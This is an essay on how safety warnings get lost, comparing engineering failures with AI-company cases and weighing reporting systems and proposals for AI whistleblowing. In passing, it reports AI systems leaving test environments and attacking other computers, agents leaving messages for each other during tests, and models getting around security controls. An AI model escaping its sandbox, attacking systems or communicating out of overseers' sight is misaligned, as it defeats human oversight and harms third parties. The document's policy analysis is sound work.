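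A general call to leave therefore seems too broad. An employee who knows of a specific hazard should usually stay long enough to raise it in writing and get an answer, since legislators can later demand that correspondence by name. Leaving makes more sense once the company has refused, or when the employee objects to the whole enterprise and no internal reply could satisfy them. Before leaving, they should note which documents exist, who holds them and when they were written, without taking copies they have no right to. A committee with subpoena power can use such a list even years later, and a minority party whose letters the company ignores may control the committees after the next election.

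## Where warnings stopped: the engineering and AI cases compared

In nine of the cases, somebody with technical knowledge objected and a dated harm followed. The table lists them in order of the harm.

| Case | Who first held the warning | Furthest body it reached before the harm | Kind of stopping point | Time from warning to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 1972 | Three BART engineers | The state legislature | Received and overruled by the board | About 11 months |
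| DC-10, 1974 | Convair's director of product engineering | Convair's managers | Withheld from McDonnell Douglas | 20 months |
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | NASA's Marshall centre | Withheld from the launch officials | Under a day for the advice not to launch; almost a year for the first warning about cold |
| Uber, March 2018 | A manager in test operations | The head of the self-driving unit | None established | 5 days |
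| 737 MAX, October 2018 | A Boeing employee acting for the FAA | His colleagues at Boeing | Withheld from the FAA | At least 22 months |
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | OpenAI | Microsoft | Received and overruled | Unknown |
| Titan, 2023 | OceanGate's director of marine operations | OSHA | Sent to someone without authority | 5 years 5 months |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | OpenAI staff | OpenAI's leaders | Received and overruled | About 8 months |
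| Hugging Face, 2026 | Two OpenAI employees | OpenAI's top executives | Received and overruled | "Months" |

The table includes only warnings that were followed by a specific accident. It therefore omits Shane Jones, who got his complaint about Microsoft's image generator to a board committee, Senate staff and a federal agency, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says his memo reached OpenAI's directors. Both got further than most of the people in the table, so leaving out such cases makes reporting look somewhat more futile than it is.

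### Patterns in nine cases

In four of the nine cases, people with authority received the warning and overruled it. In three others, someone withheld it from the next organization or group that would have considered it. The Titan complaint went to an agency that had no power over vessels, and Uber's executives had too little time to respond for anyone to know what they would have done.

Five of the nine warnings never left the company where they began, and two more reached only a customer or partner. The BART and Titan warnings reached an outside public body before the harm, but neither body acted in time. As far as is publicly known, none of the warnings reached a regulator that could have stopped the activity.

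Lack of time explains few of these failures. At least six warnings came months or years ahead.

With only nine cases, moving one to another category changes both categories' shares by 11 percentage points. Even if the nine were a random sample of failed warnings, which they are not, a standard 95% confidence interval for "four in nine" would run from about 14% to 79%.

The categories also depend on which handover we count. The table uses the last one, but executives at OceanGate and Thiokol had already overruled the warnings about the Titan and Challenger before then. If we count every case in which someone who could have stopped the activity refused to act on the warning, at any stage, the total rises from four to six. Most of these warnings reached someone who could have acted, so faster delivery alone would not have been enough.

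If Uber's self-driving car counts as AI, all three withheld warnings come from engineering and three of the four overruled ones come from AI. But the engineering and AI cases came to light in different ways, so this pattern doesn't show that AI executives are readier to overrule their staff. Investigators and courts that could demand files uncovered the three withheld warnings, including some that had reached only a few colleagues. All four AI cases came out through the press, and employees who talk to journalists have often already gone to executives and been refused. A warning that a middle manager at an AI company quietly dropped probably wouldn't be in the table yet.

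OpenAI appears in three of the four AI rows, once as the company giving the warning. How often it appears may also reflect who talks to reporters. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their strongest systems left test environments and attacked other computers. No comparable emails from staff at those companies have come out, though staff may have written some.

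### What AI staff lack

Thiokol's engineers could argue for a specific temperature limit, 53°F. An AI researcher who thinks a test has too little monitoring usually has no agreed figure for how much is enough. Developers do publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company writes its own and can revise them. An executive can therefore reject a concern without contradicting any outside standard.

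An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, so someone who doubts its design can go to an official who could refuse to certify it. No American law requires a licence to release a frontier model.

Engineers also have professional codes that put public safety first, and societies that sometimes take up a member's cause, as one did for the BART engineers. Computing societies have codes too, but AI researchers don't have to join a society to work, so a researcher who refuses to approve a model generally has only their own judgement to cite.

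These differences are easy to exaggerate, since the engineers also failed to get their warnings acted on, and the FAA's powers did not prevent the DC-10 crash. A threshold or a licence gives dissenters something to appeal to, but someone still has to enforce it.

The more important difference is probably how much one company can control. A frontier developer may hold the logs that would prove a concern and decide what an outside evaluator can see. Its shares may also make up most of the dissenter's savings. OpenAI, for example, controlled METR's access and employed METR's main technical contact, whom it fired in October 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, says the OpenAI shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing made up 85% of his family's net worth.

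AI staff do have the advantage that pausing a software test costs far less than rebuilding a fleet of aircraft, so a weaker warning should be enough to justify a pause.

### Were these cases chosen because the warnings were right?

The table includes only cases that ended in harm, so a defender of the executives could argue that it proves very little. If a company receives a hundred warnings and ninety-nine are mistaken, an executive who overrules all of them will be right ninety-nine times, but the table will include only the one error.

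The objection is right that we can't use the nine cases to estimate how often overruling a warning is a mistake, or how likely the next warning is to be sound. We can use them to see how a sound warning gets lost, which is what someone reconstructing a warning's path needs to know. But the objection partly applies there too. If executives also answer mistaken warnings by talking about the schedule, then finding such answers before accidents doesn't show that they cause accidents. To check, we can look at a warning that people acted on and one that was probably wrong.

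The Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan finished in 1977, stands on columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. In 1978 a student writing a thesis phoned William LeMessurier, the tower's chief structural engineer, to ask about winds that strike the corners. According to *Blown Away*, an article by Dat Duthinh, an engineer at the US standards agency NIST, LeMessurier said the city's code covered only winds that hit the flat sides. But the question led him back to the wind-tunnel results.

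The New Yorker revealed the story in 1995 in an article headed *City Perils*. By its account, LeMessurier found that corner winds increased the strain in half of the tower's diagonal braces by 40%. The braces would normally have withstood this, but he had recently learned that their joints were bolted, not welded as he had designed them. Welders strengthened the joints at night while tenants used the building by day. A hurricane approached on 1 September, before the work was finished, but turned away.

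The warning got through because the student's question went straight to LeMessurier, who could check it and whom the owner would believe. LeMessurier was also criticising his own building, so nobody could easily accuse him of exaggerating for his own benefit. The student had only asked a question, so under the definition used here the dissent began with LeMessurier. The student's identity is in doubt. NIST names Diane Hartley, but LeMessurier remembered a young man, and another former student says he made the call.

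Decades later, Duthinh and his colleagues recalculated the wind loads. The original wind-tunnel data are still confidential, so they used tests of a tower with similar proportions, in which 500 sensors took 1,000 readings a second for each of a dozen wind directions. They found that winds hitting the flat sides put the greatest demand on the structure. Engineers Ireland's *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* reports the same conclusion. If the tower was designed to withstand those winds, it could also withstand corner winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded, and the repair was unnecessary.

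That "if" matters, because the calculation doesn't establish that the tower was safe against winds on its flat sides, and the data come from another building. Still, the most famous warning that got through may have overstated the danger. Nobody can tell from the outcome, since the tower would be standing either way. Secrecy also kept other engineers from checking LeMessurier's reasoning for 17 years. I think he was right to act on what he believed, given the harm a collapse in Manhattan would have done, but his success is weak evidence that dissenters are usually correct.

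In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, told the company that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022) reports that he went public after a vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and the head of responsible innovation, Jen Gennai, rejected his evidence. Google put him on leave in June and dismissed him in July for breaking employment and data security rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

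Experts outside Google mostly agreed with the company. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who had no reason to defend Google because it had fired her too. She said such systems model how people express intentions but do not develop intentions themselves.

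Lemoine's claim was more about what the model was than what it might do, so it is safety dissent only in a loose sense. But its path looks much like those in the table. An employee took a concern to senior people, they rejected it, and he lost his job. An investigator who knew only the path couldn't have told his claim from a sound warning.

Google says it reviewed Lemoine's evidence and told him there was no evidence for sentience and a lot against it. That reply addressed his claim, whereas the OpenAI executives' reply about the schedule did not address their employees' concern. An outsider who read both replies could have seen this difference before either outcome was known. It is therefore fairer to judge managers by how well their company answers a concern than by whether the concern later comes true.

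### Why most flagged concerns may be false alarms

Even a careful company will investigate many concerns that come to nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that employees raise 1,000 concerns, of which 2% point to serious harm, and that a review catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The review would flag 116 concerns, of which only 18 point to serious harm.

| | Points to serious harm | Does not | Total |
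|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged concerns, about 15%, are real. The review is quite accurate, but harmless concerns are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

A flag raises the chance of serious harm from 2% to about 15%, a risk few people would accept when boarding an aircraft. A manager would therefore be mistaken to dismiss flagged concerns because five in six are false alarms. But treating every flag as proof and canceling the product would be the wrong decision most of the time.

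The sensible response is to take small, reversible steps, such as pausing the test, saving the logs and asking someone else to look. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than about six and a half times as bad as the pause. Delaying a hacking test by a day easily meets that standard if the alternative might be a break-in at another company.

If a second review of the flagged concerns is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, it would keep about 16 of the 18 real concerns and 10 of the 98 false ones, so about 62% of those left would be real. That might justify a costly step such as withdrawing a product. But the two reviews together would miss nearly 4 of the original 20 real concerns. A company should therefore keep the pause in place until the second review is finished, and let a dissenter reopen a rejected concern with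 new evidence.

These numbers are also a reason not to punish people for being wrong. A company that disciplined everyone whose flagged concern came to nothing would punish 98 people. The 18 with real concerns could not have known beforehand that they would be spared, so some of them would keep quiet next time.

All of this depends on the assumption that 2% of concerns are real before review, a rate nobody has measured for technical warnings at AI companies. With the same review, about 2% of flagged concerns would be real if the starting rate were 0.2%, but half would be if it were 10%. A concern that comes with test results or a specific mechanism is presumably more likely to be real before review than a general worry, so dissenters have good reason to include such details.

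The closest thing to a real figure comes from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made to 4,052 organisations in 2025, and the median organisation substantiated 44% of its reports. The 44% is not a suitable substitute for the 2% in the calculation, because workplace conduct is the largest category and confirming a complaint about a rude manager does not confirm a danger. The organisations also judged the reports themselves, which may partly explain why they substantiated only 16% of complaints about retaliation.

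### Studies with larger samples

Statistical studies cover far more companies than the nine cases, but mostly count other kinds of complaint.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed NAVEX data on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies to learn whether a large number of reports means a company has more problems or is better at finding them. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits, which suggests they were better at finding problems.

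*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' own summary of an earlier draft, reports the size of the effect in a sample of over 900 companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less paid in settlements the next year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. More internal reporting was not associated with more reports to regulators, so executives have little reason to fear that a busy internal channel will send staff to the government.

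The study can't establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less, and the draft found that companies that actively used these systems tended to be more profitable. The study also had no access to the text of the reports. More than half concerned human resources, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety, which is mostly distinct from product safety. An AI company could therefore receive many hotline reports without any of them raising concerns about a model.

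The best-known evidence on people who go outside the company concerns fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to identify who started each exposure. Of the frauds that did not come out through the company's own governance, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

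"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" credits a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, although the press usually calls Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower. This matters for tracing a warning, because the person who becomes famous for it may have joined a process that somebody else began.

Employees who spoke up seem to have faced severe consequences. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. However, these are the employees' own allegations, and the sample had only 27 employee cases. The percentages are consistent with 14 people out of 17. The draft also gives both 37% and 45% as the share of employees who concealed their identity. Because the study includes only people who decided to speak, it probably understates the consequences that those who stayed silent expected.

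Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. In health care, people who report false claims against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, although their data end only two years later. That is discouraging for anyone who expects the new AI laws to work through protection alone. Such rewards would be hard to copy for AI, because the government recovers no money from a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

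The only collection about AI and technology companies is much smaller. AIWI published six cases of named whistleblowers and summaries of 16 anonymous reports, chosen from more than 70 it had found. It says all six named cases had some effect on the company. But it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect, and a case that drew no scrutiny would probably not have been well known enough to include. According to its entries, four of the six people went to their employers first.

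Three of the six later founded organisations, and Jones was still at Microsoft when AIWI last updated the collection in March 2026. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed.

The 16 anonymous reports date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, which could mean that those companies have more problems or that their staff talk to journalists more. AIWI worked from public sources and asked the whistleblowers to review their case studies, but did not contact the companies. Its collection is useful for finding cases to investigate, but judging a particular dispute would still require the company's account.

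## Reporting routes that do not depend on one gatekeeper

When Convair's managers decided not to send Dan Applegate's memo to McDonnell Douglas, he had no official way to send it himself. Some people in his position now have an official route. American pilots can report a hazard to an agency that has no power to punish them, and employees who report securities fraud can earn millions of dollars. Nobody designed these systems for AI, but both have a long enough record to judge.

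### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and only just cleared the high ground. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for telling other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The FAA started a confidential reporting programme the following year. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that people would hesitate to confide in the agency that could penalise them. So it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

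NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an event or a hazard, online or on paper.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days.
3. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, the analysts can send an alert, without names, to a body with the authority to fix it.
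4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details.
5. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter, returns the top strip of the form as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
6. Reports that the analysts select for fuller study go into a public database.

The strip can spare the reporter a penalty. If they broke a rule by accident and filed within 10 days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, events that show a lack of competence, or people the FAA found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA says that it is barred from asking NASA who filed a report and that NASA is barred from disclosing this to it.

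The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 in total. Immunity is only part of why people report, since AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42% of reports did not involve broken rules.

NASA had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. It can't order anyone to fix a problem, but after one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather. After another, the FAA corrected a chart. NASA chose these examples as successes and doesn't give a success rate with them.

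In the weeks after the Lion Air crash, American pilots filed ASRS reports about the 737 MAX, and one captain complained that the flight manual left out far too much. Journalists found these reports in the public database only after the second crash. Handling them faster would probably have made no difference, because the FAA let the MAX keep flying despite its own analysts' forecast of more crashes.

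Because reports are voluntary, ASRS can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but this does not show that flying became safer. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when they are not. The public database also contains only some of the reports. InvestigateWest, a non-profit newsroom, reported in an older article that staff fully processed only 20% of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

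The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) helps when an employer withholds a warning from the rest of the industry, or when fear of punishment keeps someone quiet. It helps much less when officials receive a warning and overrule it.

A confidential reporting system like the one for pilots would be harder to run for AI. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away. AI researchers fear their employers, and a neutral agency can't make promises on an employer's behalf. Thousands of pilots may fly the same approach, but perhaps a dozen people know about a particular model test, so removing a name might not hide who wrote the report. Destroying the original reports would also prevent a later investigator from using them to establish who knew about a hazard and when.

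### Paying for reports

The SEC's reward programme, which Congress created in 2010, offers people money for the risk they take in reporting. Someone who voluntarily supplies original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties receives between 10% and 30% of what the government collects from the companies and people who broke securities law (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

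The table combines that report with figures from Whistleblower Network News' *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments* and the law firm Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* It separates out tips from two people who together send thousands a year.

| Fiscal year | Total awards | Tips from the two people | Tips from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
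| 2023 | About $600 million | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | About $255 million | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 12,000 | 15,000 |

SEC whistleblower awards recovered to a total of more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, when the agency made 65 awards (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Annual totals swing because a few cases dominate them, such as a single 2023 award worth almost $279 million.

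Most people who claim an award get nothing. In 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and refused 275, some of whom had sent information that its staff never used.

Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for such programmes, reports warnings that smaller awards will discourage people from coming forward. In 2025, awards fell by about three quarters, while tips from everyone except the two frequent senders rose by about a third. These figures don't support the warnings so far, but people may take longer than a year to notice the smaller awards, and each year's awards mostly reflect tips sent much earlier.

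The same site cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that rewards increase the number of reports. The additional reports may not be useful, however. The health care comparison by Dyck and colleagues is better evidence because they counted frauds that employees had exposed, but health care differs from other industries in more ways than its rewards.

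Employers worry that rewards tempt staff to bypass internal channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* quotes an SEC figure that about 75% of those who received awards in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their company. So a reward evidently doesn't stop people from telling their employer. But the figure covers only successful claimants, and the SEC may pay more to people who reported internally, so it doesn't show what everyone else did. To find out whether rewards weaken internal channels, researchers would need to compare how often staff use them with and without a reward on offer.

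The programme is of limited use to AI dissenters because it pays only when somebody has broken securities law. A researcher might qualify by showing that a company lied to investors about its safety testing, an argument that Anthropic's staff can make more easily now that the company has sold shares to the public. The SEC could then fine the company, but it has no authority over how anyone tests a model, so the hazard may remain. A reward can partly make up for a lost career, but it usually arrives years later.

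### Boeing after the 2020 reform

A Boeing employee who was supposed to be acting for the FAA kept his concerns about MCAS from the agency. Boeing had chosen and paid him. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, partly to let such employees speak to the agency directly.

Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer can still propose people for this work, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one. Another section, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, lets the FAA fine a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with them. It defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, or as assigning them duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. A supervisor who quietly passes someone over for promotion would be hard to catch under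 either definition.

The interference rule also kept a gatekeeper, because employees must report interference to an office in their own company. That office investigates, then sends the report and its findings to the FAA. If employees use only this channel, the FAA first learns about pressure at Boeing from the company itself. As of October 2024, the FAA had not made Boeing supply enough detail about such allegations.

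*Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, a Bloomberg story by Levin, reports that 35% of the Boeing employees in an FAA survey raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence.

The 2020 law also ordered a closer review by an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. The panel published 27 findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

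The panel thought Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish people through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still reported to the old ones. When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, Boeing didn't provide any.

Boeing had several internal channels for safety concerns, and employees didn't understand which to use or when. They doubted that Speak Up, the company's preferred channel, would keep them anonymous, and mostly took concerns to their managers instead. The panel could not verify that managers recorded these concerns or resolved them systematically. In some cases, a manager might investigate a report from within their own chain of command.

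Boeing's staff could raise concerns through other routes but still chose their managers, presumably because they knew them. An independent route therefore needs to be simple and familiar before anyone urgently needs it. A company also needs to require managers to log the concerns they hear in conversation, as the panel recommended.

Warnings could also fail after reaching the FAA. Its staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's specialists without consulting them. The House committee had found the same problem in its inquiry into the MAX. A law that brings an engineer's objection to a regulator doesn't by itself ensure that the regulator's managers will listen to it.

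The panel relied mainly on interviews and did not count how often retaliation happened, so it can't say how much better or worse Boeing had become. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Proposals for AI

AI has no equivalent of ASRS or of the FAA's approved representatives. Several proposals would create something similar.

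| Proposal | Stopping points it addresses | Stopping points it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A government hotline or reporting office | Withheld by managers; sent to someone without authority, if the office has powers or must forward the report | Received and overruled by the office |
| A shared incident database | Withheld by one company from the others | Received and overruled; ended by punishment, if colleagues can guess the author |
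| Evaluators who work inside the company | Withheld or softened by managers | Received and overruled; ended by contract, if the company can withdraw access |
| A duty to answer dissent in writing | Withheld by a manager who never replies; softened in later retellings | Received and overruled, though with a record of who did it and why |

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that any federal law should set up a hotline or government office to receive reports about AI risks. Employees would have an obvious place to go, and their reports would reach people equipped to handle them. This could have helped David Lochridge, whose complaint about the Titan got lost between two agencies.

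The law should protect reports to the hotline and to at least one other body with separate authority, such as a state attorney general. LawAI adds that companies would worry less about their secrets if the hotline were the only protected route, but that would make the hotline a single gatekeeper. As the arithmetic for Challenger showed, extra routes add little if they all pass through the same person.

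The AI Incident Database mostly collects events that the press has already covered. A database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would also take reports of near misses from staff, remove the names and send the reports to other developers. If a company had reported early in 2026 that its agents were leaving messages for each other during tests, staff elsewhere would have had a reason to look for the same thing.

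Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, describes proposals that OpenAI published in September, including incident-reporting rules, protocols for independent assessment, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. These could supply a database with better material than the press does. But they concern what models do, and none that Stanciuc lists would require a company to pass on or answer an employee's objection.

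Sam Altman and Senator Mark Kelly have both spoken in favour of placing evaluators inside AI companies. The US nuclear regulator has long stationed inspectors at power plants. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have read the alert and asked the on-call staff why the test was continuing, without relying on an employee to speak out.

Working closely together also causes problems. The Boeing panel found that FAA staff were on good terms with the company's representatives and sometimes put them in a difficult position by asking for information outside their official duties. OpenAI's dispute with METR's former contact shows how serious these problems can become when no written rules cover what staff may say. The law, not just a contract, should guarantee evaluators' access and specify what employees may tell them.

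Nuclear regulatory staff who file a formal objection already receive a decision with reasons. The same duty would require AI companies to give a written answer to any employee who put a safety concern in writing. The answer would have to address the hazard, name the person who decided, and arrive before the activity went ahead if at all possible. The two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring received an answer about the release schedule, whereas under this duty the company would have had to address their concern about monitoring.

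Requiring a written answer to each warning is the least ambitious proposal and probably the best place to start. Several of the warnings compared earlier reached people with authority, who overruled them. Neither new routes nor a written answer prevents that, but an executive who must sign a statement that the monitoring is adequate has a reason to check first. The requirement works better if the board's safety committee gets a copy of both the warning and the answer, since a company could otherwise file bad answers that nobody else reads.

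### Cost, secrecy and weak reports

A company needs few staff to answer concerns in writing. If it received 1,000 a year and spent four hours on each, it would need 4,000 hours, or a little over two full-time employees. A hotline costs more because its staff must be able to judge a dispute about a model test, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) suggests that an understaffed service can still be useful if someone reads every report and passes on the urgent ones.

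Security is a more serious objection. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's employees. Confidential reports to an official largely avoid this problem, but a hotline or database would hold descriptions of many companies' worst weaknesses in one place, making it a target for spies. The office receiving the reports could ask for a short description first and inspect sensitive files at the company to avoid storing them.

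Two people flooded the SEC with about 44% of all the tips it received in 2025. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, but that doesn't deter people who send tips without claiming one. The problem could be worse for an AI hotline, because anyone can now use a language model to write hundreds of technical-sounding reports in an afternoon.

Accepting reports only from named insiders would solve this but exclude the people who most need anonymity. A lawyer or an outside organisation could instead confirm that a sender works at the company without revealing who they are. Unconfirmed reports could go into a slower queue rather than be discarded, since a contractor or a victim may also have noticed a real problem.

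A duty to answer needs a limit too, or one employee could tie up a safety team by sending the same complaint every day. The company could answer once and reply again only if the employee brought new evidence. Someone outside the management line should decide whether evidence is new, because a manager who has already rejected a concern will tend to dismiss any further evidence for it.
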